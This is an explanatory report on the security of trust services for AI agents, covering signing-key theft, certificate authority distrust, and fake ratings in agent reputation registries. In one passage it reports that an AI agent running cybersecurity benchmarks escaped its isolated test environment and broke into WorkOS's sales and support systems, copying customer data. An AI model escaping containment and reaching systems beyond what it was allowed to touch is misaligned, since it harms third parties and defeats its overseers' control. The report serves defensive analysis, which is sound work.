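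Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. Microsoft added further restrictions in August and gave the flaw a public catalogue number, CVE-2025-55241, on September 4. In its notice, the company told customers they did not need to do anything. Neither Microsoft nor Mollema found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* (2025). That is reassuring because Microsoft has internal records that its customers can't see, but customers had no logs to check for themselves whether an outsider had read their directories.

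### An AI agent inside WorkOS

WorkOS supplies other software companies with login systems and tools for registering and authenticating AI agents. On October 30, 2026, it discovered that an outsider had got into an internal application used by its sales and customer-facing teams. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), which WorkOS published three days later, reports signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework.

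WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies the intruder as an AI agent that nobody had directed at the company. A security researcher was using it to run cybersecurity benchmarks when it escaped from its isolated test environment. After reading the first bulletin, the researcher contacted WorkOS and supplied technical evidence, which an independent forensics firm matched against the company's logs. The update also says the researcher confirmed deleting the data without sharing it.

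The agent reached data from WorkOS's sales and customer support systems:

- names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles of business contacts
- account histories and notes on customer relationships
- summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations, a few of which included email addresses of customers' own users
- information about how customers used WorkOS products, including whether their login connections were working

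WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached its production services or their application data. The forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only the sales and support data. Neither bulletin reports a stolen signing key or a forged credential, so this was a far milder incident than the theft at Microsoft. WorkOS still warned customers that details from past conversations could make a fraudulent request look genuine, and an identity provider's customers may be used to acting on its security advice.

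The agent first got in on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30. The company noticed only after the copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. A deliberate human attacker would have had the same five days and might have used them to look for a way into more sensitive systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run.

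### Protecting the keys

All three cases involved an older system the company was already moving away from. Microsoft planned to give its consumer accounts the same automatic key replacement as its business accounts. It also had a newer interface to Entra ID with better logging. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not the tool the agent entered. Companies that run trust services will always have some old systems, and a key or check in an old system can matter as much as one in the newest.

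The Board recommended protections, each of which at least one major cloud provider already used. The table shows what the main ones could have changed. Its entries on WorkOS and Entra ID are inferences from the published accounts.

| Protection | Storm-0558 | Entra ID flaw | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys held in secure hardware | Might have prevented the theft, but nobody knows how it happened | No effect, since nobody stole a key | No effect |
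| Regular replacement of keys | The 2016 key would have been useless by 2023 | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow scope | Organisations' mail would have rejected a consumer key | A proper tenant check would have closed the gap | Probably limited the harm, since the tool drew only on sales and support systems |
| Logs that customers can read | Revealed the intrusion to the State Department, and might have alerted other victims | Could have let customers look for abuse | Little effect, but better internal monitoring could have saved up to five days |

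A hardware security module signs credentials without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server attached to it may still be able to request signatures, but only while inside the operator's network. After the theft, Microsoft set out to hold all its identity signing keys in such modules and to fully automate key replacement, which would remove the risk of human error. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the keys for consumer and business logins had moved into hardware by September 2024. Microsoft has also been moving the machines that sign credentials to confidential computing, which protects data in memory while a program is using it. Microsoft says about 95% of the signing machines for Entra ID had moved by November 2025.

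Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful, but a badly timed replacement can cause an outage. Suppose a registry replaces its key every 30 days, its credentials last 24 hours, and merchants refresh their stored copies of the public keys once a week. If the registry starts signing with a new key before merchants have the matching public key, they will reject honest agents. So it should publish the new public key a week early, and keep the old one valid for a day after last signing with it. A stolen key would then be usable for at most 7 + 30 + 1 = 38 days, as long as merchants respect the end date published with it. By comparison, Microsoft's 2016 key remained usable for about seven years.

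Narrowing a key's scope is harder for an agent registry than for a company like Microsoft. A Microsoft customer mostly needs to accept logins from its own staff, so a separate key for each customer would confine most thefts to one organisation. If a registry used a separate key for each of 20 developers, every merchant would still accept all 20, so a thief who stole one could reach every merchant. However, the thief could impersonate only that developer's agents, and the registry would have to replace only those credentials. This works only if merchants check which key belongs to which developer, and Microsoft's mail service failed at a similar check.

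The registry could sign with a different key for each merchant, so that someone who stole one key could forge credentials for only that merchant. An agent would then need a separate credential for every merchant it visited. The registry's operator would learn where each agent shopped, and would have to be online whenever an agent tried a new merchant.

Another protection is to record every credential when it is issued and accept only those on record. Google does this where it can. The check would have stopped Storm-0558's logins, because Microsoft had never issued the credentials they used. But the Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider, and a merchant that relies on a registry has much the same problem. Merchants could ask the registry about each credential, but then every purchase would need a live check, which would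 fail in an outage. Other protections include threshold signing, which makes forgery harder by splitting a signing key among several holders, and public logs, which make forgery easier to notice.

Security logs are useful only if someone analyses them. The US Commerce Department had not bought the premium licence, and Microsoft could not supply records of earlier activity because it had never collected them. The Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs and keep them for at least six months. But it also heard that few organisations analysed the log that had alerted the State Department, and that smaller ones would find this difficult. A small shop is even less likely to study how agents with valid credentials behave, so free logs would mainly help large relying parties and the security firms that smaller ones hire.

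### Whether specialists guard keys better

One argument for centralization is that thousands of small firms would guard their own keys much worse than a central operator does. Few could afford secure hardware, overnight monitoring for intruders or a team to test their defences. Microsoft says it put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on its security programme for 11 months. A central operator can also repair a flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft closed the Entra ID flaw worldwide three days after Mollema's report. If each customer had run its own copy of the faulty software, some might still not have updated it.

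The argument is strong if risk is measured by the average number of firms affected. Suppose 1,000 shops each guard their own key, and each has a 2% chance a year of having it stolen. An average of 20 shops a year are then affected. If they all rely on a specialist's key instead, and that key has a 0.1% chance a year of being stolen, the average falls to one shop a year.

| | 1,000 separate keys | One specialist's key |
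|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft per key, per year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average number of shops affected per year | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that a theft affects all 1,000 in the same year | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The shops gain on average, but they now share a small risk of all being hit at once. A simultaneous theft may also cost each shop more, because security firms would be overwhelmed and honest agents could not prove their identity anywhere. In this example, sharing remains the better choice unless a theft costs each shop at least 20 times as much when it hits all of them as when it hits only one.

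The 0.1% is the weak point in the calculation, because a key that opens 1,000 shops is worth far more to a thief than a key that opens one, and so attracts more capable attackers. Investigators connect Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose login devices had tens of millions of users. Intruders also issued false website certificates that year through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. If more capable attackers raised the specialist's risk to 2%, the average number of shops affected would be the same as with separate keys, but the risk of a simultaneous theft would be 20 times what it is at 0.1%. Nobody has published a reliable rate of key thefts among large operators, and there are too few known cases to estimate one.

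A large provider isn't necessarily a careful one. The Board found that other major cloud providers had protections in 2023 that Microsoft lacked, although Microsoft had more than a billion customers. The Entra ID flaw was still there after well over a year of Microsoft's large security programme, and an outsider found it. In SecurityWeek's report, Rob Demain, who runs a security company, recommends spreading work across several providers to depend less on any one of them.

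Small firms can get professional protection for their keys without sharing one. A specialist can run the secure hardware and keep a separate key in it for each customer. Oracle's cloud already requires each customer to have its own key pair, and Amazon gives each customer separate keys for its users. Separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen, though a flaw in the specialist's software could still affect every customer.

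Customers also need a way to tell a careful specialist from a careless one before a theft. The Board recommended that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency check each year which protections the major cloud providers serving the US government use, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer. No equivalent check appears to exist for agent registries.

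## Withdrawing trust from a widely used authority

Merchants who learn that a registry is unreliable can protect themselves by refusing its credentials. But this also shuts out every honest agent that carries one, so refusal does more harm as more agents depend on the registry. This problem has been documented longest in website security.

A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a web address, then signs a certificate linking that address to the site's public key. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox accept certificates only from authorities on an approved list. If a browser maker removes an authority from its list, users see a warning when they visit any site that still uses one of that authority's certificates.

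An authority can normally vouch for any site, however few customers it has. The harm a bad authority can do therefore depends little on its size, but the number of legitimate sites that break when browsers remove it grows with its market share.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, describes how an intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and forged a first certificate on July 10. Fox-IT identified at least 531 forged certificates. One was valid for Google's sites, and from August 4 someone used it on a large scale to pose as Google and intercept people's connections. The attack reached 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several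 people can share an address. The attacker could probably read victims' Gmail and use it to reset their passwords for other services.

DigiNotar discovered forged certificates on July 19. It revoked the ones it found but didn't tell the browser makers or the Dutch government. It stayed silent for almost six weeks, until a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome detected the forgery because it makes extra checks on certificates for Google's own sites.

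Investigators could not list all the forgeries and block them, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, someone had tampered with the logs, and some forgeries might have looked identical to real certificates. DigiNotar's online checking service also returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise, which was standard practice. On September 1 the company began approving only certificates in its own records, which in effect revoked the unknown forgeries.

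Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar within days of the news about its forged certificates. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) cites the company's silence, the unknown number of forgeries and reports that people were using them. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had reported its forged certificates immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only those certificates. Treating the two differently gave other authorities a reason to report forgeries quickly.

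At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under a state programme, which officials believed were safe. On September 2, Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the server that issued those certificates. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar that night and took over the company's operations, but it did not switch off the certificates. Ministers told parliament in a letter, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), that switching them off abruptly would probably cause serious disruption to traffic between computers. DigiNotar had tens of thousands of certificates in use.

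*De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, found that the state had not known how many of these certificates each public body held or what they were for. Microsoft's update made Windows reject every DigiNotar authority on the company's list, including those for the state programme. Officials persuaded Microsoft to delay the update in the Netherlands by a week. DigiNotar, by then bankrupt, revoked the state certificates on September 28 and most of the others on November 1. The tax authority kept using its certificates with extra security measures.

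van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, attributes the escalation from a problem to a disaster partly to the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. For a while, the government in effect told citizens to go back to pen and paper when dealing with it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

### Symantec and Entrust

Browser makers moved much more slowly against Symantec, one of the largest authorities. In March 2017, the Google Chrome team announced that Symantec had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper checks, up from an initial count of 127. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates without adequate supervision.

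Symantec's certificates had made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, though that share had since fallen. They also accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks. The Chrome team cautioned that the 42% figure greatly overstated the likely disruption because it gave heavy weight to busy sites, many of which replaced their certificates automatically.

Google first proposed reducing the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine, in stages. After months of discussion, it settled on a plan that *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert* (Böck, 2017) calls significantly milder. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces the timetable.

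| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1, 2017 | Another company starts issuing certificates for Symantec's customers on a new system |
| April 17, 2018 | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 1, 2016 |
| October 23, 2018 | Chrome rejects all certificates from Symantec's old system |

Google withdrew trust from the older certificates first because Symantec had been required to record every certificate in public logs since June 2016. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site owners again two weeks before the April deadline. Google had avoided setting deadlines around the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

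Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates for free. Even so, 3.5% of the top million websites still had certificates due for rejection in July 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. DigiCert's own estimate in September was 1–2%, according to Rowley (2018), *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust of Symantec-Issued TLS*. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* announced that Firefox would not reject the certificates until its next version because well over 1% of top sites were still not ready. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay put users at additional risk.

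No browser maker wants to be the only one to reject an authority. The Chrome team noted that when this happens, people often blame the browser for the errors. Markham, who worked on Mozilla's policy, had proposed December 2017 as the date for rejecting the older certificates. Once Google chose April, keeping the earlier date would have made Mozilla the first to risk breaking sites, and Markham would have needed wider approval within Mozilla.

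Google used a gentler method in 2024 against Entrust, a smaller authority, though a market share figure for Entrust to compare with Symantec's 30% is hard to find. Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's complaint of repeated compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome would reject only certificates that Entrust issued after October 31, 2024, a date Google later moved to November 11, according to Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024). Sites could keep their existing certificates until they expired and then renew with another authority, so the cutoff did not have to break any site.

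Rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date works when an authority has been careless, but not when its signing key has been stolen, because the thief can backdate forgeries. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla gave a similar warning about DigiNotar when a reader asked whether an attacker could forge the dates.

### Three million faulty certificates

Even a trustworthy authority sometimes has to withdraw a large batch of its own certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, faced this in February 2020. Site owners can publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their address, and a bug had made Let's Encrypt skip some of the required checks of these records. The bug potentially affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of those Let's Encrypt had in use, according to its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020).

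Industry rules gave the certificate authority Let's Encrypt five days to revoke all the affected certificates, although few posed any danger. In *Let's Encrypt*, a post on Mozilla's public bug tracker, jaas asked for an exemption on the authority's behalf. Mozilla replied that it never grants exemptions and that an authority must decide for itself whether revocation would do more harm than breaking the rule.

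Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates by the deadline, or 56% of those affected. Most of these had already been replaced, and it gave priority to 445 whose owners' records forbade it to issue certificates. It left the other 1,336,893 in place. About two-thirds of those were still in use, and Let's Encrypt argued that revoking them would teach people to ignore security warnings or turn off revocation checks. Its certificates last only 90 days, and the last of the affected ones had expired or been revoked by May 29.

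The decision was reasonable for a minor bug, but it showed that an authority could not revoke millions of certificates in five days without breaking many sites. Let's Encrypt concluded that people could not respond fast enough, and planned a way to notify customers' software before a revocation so that it could fetch a replacement automatically.

### When a relying party gains by withdrawing

A simple model shows why a relying party might keep a bad authority for too long. Let H be the total harm to expect if it keeps accepting the authority's credentials, and B the total cost of what breaks if it stops. If the relying party bears a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the breakage, it gains by withdrawing only when

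*a* × H > *b* × B.

Withdrawal is better for everyone taken together when H > B. The two conditions are the same only if *a* equals *b*. A relying party that bears little of the harm but much of the breakage will wait too long to withdraw.

Suppose a card network accepts credentials from a registry of 800,000 agents. The registry has been enrolling impostors, who cause $1 million of fraud a day, and it needs 100 days to fix the problem, so H is $100 million. Rejecting its credentials tomorrow would cost $50 per agent in lost business and repairs, so B is $40 million. Withdrawal would save $60 million overall. But if the network bears 5% of the fraud and 30% of the lost business and repairs, accepting the credentials costs it $5 million and rejecting them costs it $12 million, so it keeps accepting them.

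If the registry had only 300,000 agents but caused the same amount of fraud, dropping it would cost the network $4.5 million, and the network would drop it. The larger registry is safe from removal because of its size, even though its vetting is no better.

Announcing a cut-off date in advance gives agents time to move to another registry. If half of the remaining agents moved every 10 days, one eighth would be left after 30 days.

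| Notice given | Fraud before the cut-off | Breakage at the cut-off | Total cost | Cost to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 million | $40 million | $12 million |
| 15 days | $15 million | $14 million | $29 million | $5 million |
| 41 days | $41 million | $2 million | $43 million | $2.7 million |
| No cut-off | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $5 million |

About 15 days of notice is best overall, but about 41 days is best for the network. In this example, a network that ignores other people's losses still acts, but late, and giving 41 days of notice costs slightly more in total than an immediate cut-off would. If the fraud ran at $4 million a day, an immediate cut-off would be best overall.

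The browser makers' choices roughly fit this pattern. They removed DigiNotar within days because an attacker was using a forged DigiNotar certificate against hundreds of thousands of people, and DigiNotar had few customers. Removing Symantec took about 19 months because it had far more customers, and Google's case against it was based on poor supervision, not on a known attack of that kind.

The model may also help explain why the Dutch government asked Microsoft to delay its update. Most of the breakage would have been in the Netherlands, while nearly all the known victims were in Iran. The government may also have had less selfish reasons, since DigiNotar had already revoked the forged Google certificate and a sudden failure of public services could have hurt people.

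Browser makers can also withdraw trust too readily, because they don't bear most of the harm to the sites they block. One reader of Mozilla's notice accused it of acting as judge, jury and executioner towards DigiNotar's innocent customers. Veditz replied that DigiNotar's failure endangered many times more people than its removal would harm.

### If a registry held most agents

No agent registry has yet gone through anything like this, so what follows is inferred from the web's experience and the published designs. Suppose a registry that lists 60% of all agents turns out to be unreliable. A card network would have to refuse payments from those agents, including those for repeat orders that shoppers had already approved. A content delivery network would have to turn off the rule that lets listed agents past its customers' bot defences. A cloud company that accepted the registry's credentials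 would have to lock the agents out of files and business software, which could interrupt work such as paying suppliers.

As with the Dutch government's computers, often nobody would be present to click past a warning. Many companies might not know which of their processes would stop, particularly if they had never listed the agents they run.

The card network might also operate the faulty registry. It would then have to declare its own service unreliable, whereas Google and Mozilla mostly judged other companies. Merchants and content delivery networks could stop trusting the registry themselves, but any that did so first would risk losing sales to competitors that still admitted the agents.

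Replacing agents' credentials could take much longer than replacing website certificates. Let's Encrypt's customers replaced 1.7 million certificates in less than 48 hours because software can prove control of a web address. An agent that acts for a verified shopper may need that person's identity checked again. If 3 million shoppers had to enrol again and other registries could check 50,000 a day, re-enrolment would take 60 days.

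Short-lived credentials help most when the operator is still trustworthy. If a bug affects a million one-hour credentials, the operator can fix it and wait an hour for the faulty ones to expire. Short lifetimes help less when relying parties want to stop trusting the operator itself. Under a cut-off like Entrust's, a website with a year left on its certificate has a year to find another authority, but an agent with a one-hour credential has an hour. Relying parties would have to announce the cut-off date early enough to give agents the time that long-lived certificates gave websites.

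Short lifetimes do have an indirect benefit, because they force customers to automate renewal. The Chrome team wanted new Symantec certificates to last at most nine months, partly so that all sites could move within that time if the team had to take further action. An agent whose software fetches a new credential every hour could switch to another registry by changing its settings, if its developer had already enrolled it there.

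### Large authorities that browsers removed

The web's record gives some reason for optimism. Dirkx found that the DigiNotar crisis did not seriously disrupt services, and the Dutch government reported that payments, Schiphol airport and the national railway were unaffected. Dirkx also credits luck, because the worst news arrived on a Friday and officials had the weekend to respond. Symantec is stronger evidence. It had once issued nearly a third of valid certificates, yet browser makers stopped trusting its old system, and there is little sign of lasting damage to the web.

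These removals succeeded under favourable conditions. Site owners could get an equivalent certificate from another authority, and Symantec's customers could get one for free. Google and Mozilla agreed on almost the same final date, so neither had to take all the blame. Symantec's customers also had more than a year to move. They would not have had that long if someone had stolen Symantec's signing key.

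Relying parties can create some of these conditions before they need them. Merchants could accept credentials from at least two registries, and card networks could require developers to enrol important agents with both. They could also test a removal on a small scale. In August 2018, Mozilla began rejecting Symantec certificates in a test version of Firefox used by tens of thousands of people. It postponed the wider rollout after finding that many sites were still unprepared.

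## Errors and manipulation in shared reputation scores

A trust service can give merchants bad information about an agent even when it is online, its keys are safe, and its operator is widely trusted. Reputation scores are especially vulnerable because they depend on other people's reports, and some of those people have a reason to lie.

### How an agent gets its score

An operator has to decide who may report on an agent and how much each report counts. Merchants then choose a threshold and refuse agents that score below it.

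The simplest reputation score is an average of ratings. Suppose an agent has 50 ratings averaging 91 out of 100, and 1,000 merchants admit only agents that score at least 90. If one new customer gives it zero, the average falls to 50 × 91 / 51, or about 89, and all 1,000 merchants refuse the agent the next time they look it up. Even if the complaint is justified, one bad purchase in 51 is weak evidence about how the next one will go.

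If the merchants' thresholds were spread evenly between 80 and 100, the agent would lose only about 90 of them after the same fall. If each merchant kept its own score, the complaint would lower the agent's score only at the merchant where the purchase went wrong. But most merchants would never see enough of one agent to score it well, which is the reason to share scores.

Sharing a score also changes a fraudster's chances. Suppose a score wrongly approves a given fraudster 5% of the time. If 20 shops each scored the fraudster independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would approve them (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a shared score that chance is only 5%, but when the score is wrong, all 20 shops approve the fraudster. As with outages, the average is the same either way, in this case one shop approving the fraudster.

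An operator can give some reports more weight than others. If the unhappy customer in the example had no proof of purchase and the operator counted the complaint as a tenth of a rating, the agent's score would stay just under 91 and no merchant would refuse it. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the reports. Outsiders can't check Experian's weights because its formula is unpublished, but ERC-8004 publishes every rating, which has let researchers study an agent reputation system in detail.

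### ERC-8004's registries

ERC-8004 is an open standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. Its Reputation Registry collects feedback from other accounts. Its Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but that registry was not yet running on the three blockchains with the most activity in May 2026.

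For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on those three blockchains, from the launch on Ethereum on January 29 to May 13. They also fetched the files the records linked to and examined payments to agents. They counted 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
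| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description. One stock description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum registered in under eight hours and belonged to 394 accounts. Of the 2,144 that linked to a description, only 72 linked to a readable file.

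A merchant can't assume that a registered agent exists, and the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are in use. Empty registrations aren't evidence of fraud, though, since people also reserve domain names long before they build a website.

No central company runs ERC-8004, but each blockchain has only one registry of each type. Everyone who uses ERC-8004 on Base therefore depends on the same program and the same way of recording feedback, so a flaw in either would affect them all.

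Scores don't carry over from one blockchain to another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their two scores. This may be partly because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare. Keeping scores separate stops a manipulated score from spreading, but an honest agent then has to earn its reputation again on each blockchain.

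### Ratings that cost less than a cent

ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and rate the agent from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of feedback included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type agents commonly use.

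The few ratings with a payment receipt were no more reliable than those without any evidence. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of each group. The protocol doesn't check receipts, so a reviewer can make one up.

The Reputation Registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a single rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* by submitting one rating of

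(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

The range of feedback values in ERC-8004 is open by design, so that developers can use the same field for percentages, response times or revenue in dollars. An average across all of an agent's feedback can therefore mix unrelated quantities. Averaging only feedback with the same label doesn't fully solve this, because some people using the label "review" on Ethereum seem to have rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100.

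Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop the single extreme rating, but an attacker could still submit several perfect ones. The number needed to reach a threshold *t* is

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up.

The agent that fell to 89 in the earlier example would need four perfect ratings to get back to 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. Most real agents have fewer ratings, so their scores are even easier to change. The median agent on each blockchain needed one perfect rating to reach a threshold of 90.

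Attackers have little to steal so far. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but too little to attract many criminals. The attack would become much more attractive if merchants with larger orders relied on the same scores. The researchers did not examine whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

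The shares of fake reviewers are less certain than the costs. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who had the same funder. This could catch innocent people, such as two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. The researchers ignored funding from automated programs, which probably removed some of these false matches but not all.

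Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently, though. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. Liu found that a single address had written 65.8% of the feedback on Ethereum's first 10,000 agents, but treats this as a warning sign rather than proof of bad intent.

Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. The bigger problem on BNB Smart Chain and Base was that most rated agents had only flagged reviews.

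### Making fake ratings expensive

ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings. It requires merchants to choose which reviewers to include and leaves more complicated scoring to outside services. Few such services exist so far. One, Helixa, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score out of 100 for agents on Base.

If most merchants adopted the same outside scorer, they would again depend on one central service, even though the underlying ratings are public. If the scorer published its formula, anyone could recalculate the results, which is one advantage over a private score.

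Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- a single test that separates working agents from reserved names
- a fixed unit and range for each type of rating, with one standard overall rating
- a median or trimmed average in place of the plain average, and a cap on each reviewer's influence
- a link from each rating to a payment or task that the protocol can verify
- a cost for rating that rises with the rating's influence, such as a deposit that dishonest reviewers lose
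- a default filter that groups reviewers by who funded them or by verified identity

They have not built or tested these changes, and some would help little on their own. Using the median rating would protect the agent in the example from one rating of zero. But an attacker who added about as many fake ratings as there were honest ones could still control the median, and 50 fake ratings cost about 14 cents on Base. Requiring a verified payment would help more, although an owner could use a second account to pay their own agent and get most of the money back. Verified identities would make fake reviewers much harder to create, but they would also make the reputation system depend on an identity provider.

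### Limiting the money at risk

Another approach is to accept that some agents will have fake reputations and limit how much money those agents can attract. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes such a system for open agent markets, where registrations had passed 550,000 by October 2026.

In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to particular other agents instead of relying on an overall score. A buyer can pay a seller only if chains of trust between them have enough unused capacity. Suppose agent A trusts agent B for $10, and B trusts a seller for $10. A can then pay the seller up to $10, even if they have never dealt with each other. A pays the seller directly, and the chain only limits the amount.

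While the purchase is pending, the system reserves the $10 of trust on both links so that nobody else can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

| Buyer's feedback | Trust along the chain | Direct trust from buyer to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Rises by $10 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Becomes available again | No change |
| Negative | Permanently falls by $10 | No change |

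Suppose that honest agents trust a fraudster's agents for a total of $20. The fraudster can create 10,000 more agents and have them trust each other for millions of dollars. But any payment from an honest agent has to pass through one of the original trust links, which total $20, so honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with the fraudster at one time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five groups of accounts as fraudulent and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each, which did not change the amount at risk. Under two simpler policies, which set payment limits from everyone's positive feedback, 10,000 fake identities made the amount at risk 10,000 times larger. The researchers had designed those policies so that the limit rose in proportion to feedback,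 so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how a real reputation service would perform.

AgentValve also blocks many honest payments. In the Ethereum network, 44% of sample payments had no possible route because there was too little trust between the buyer and the seller. Even with the loosest route limits reported, only half of the payments went through. In simulated networks with many more links, nearly all payments went through. AgentValve would therefore be more useful in a market where many agents had already dealt with each other than in a new one. Approving a typical payment would cost $0.04 to $0.21, which is acceptable for a headset but too much for a purchase worth a few cents.

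The $20 limit applies only to what a fraudster can take at any one time. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the feedback deadline, their trust becomes available again and the fraudster can take another $20. After ten rounds, the loss would be $200. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to complain but ties up trust that honest agents could use. A malicious buyer can also tie it up by making payments, giving no feedback and starting again after each deadline.

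AgentValve also relies on a set of accounts, called TrustRoots, that supply the initial trust and are assumed to be honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from a TrustRoot, so fraudsters can't get their initial trust for free. But someone has to choose the TrustRoots, and a dishonest one could extend a large amount of trust to fraudsters. The system therefore still has a central authority, though one that decides much less than in an ordinary reputation service.

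### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when a whole market uses the same few scores. They grade bonds and other debts by how likely investors are to be repaid, from AAA down to "junk". In the years before 2008, they also graded mortgage-backed securities, which pass on the payments from thousands of home loans, and collateralized debt obligations, which bundle such securities.

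Before the 2008 financial crisis, the firms that created complex financial products also paid credit rating agencies to rate them. According to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating these products. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that Moody's had flawed computer models, too few resources despite record profits, and pressure from the firms that paid it.

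Government rules also relied on the ratings. They required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, and they tied capital standards for financial firms to ratings. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, these rules pressured the agencies to inflate their ratings, because far more investors could buy a product with a high rating. The Commission found that investors often relied on the ratings "blindly", though some were legally required to use them.

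The rating agencies made the same mistakes on many securities at once. Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. Each downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 they had cut many AAA ratings to junk. The securities contained different loans, but their ratings depended on similar assumptions about house prices and borrowers, so one wrong assumption could make thousands of ratings wrong. Checking one agency's rating against the other's would have given investors little protection, because both agencies had made much the same mistake.

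The agencies also corrected their ratings suddenly, downgrading mortgage products in large numbers beginning in July 2007. Investors whose rules required high ratings had to sell at the same time, when few others wanted to buy. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the Senate panel called these mass downgrades the "immediate trigger" of the financial crisis.

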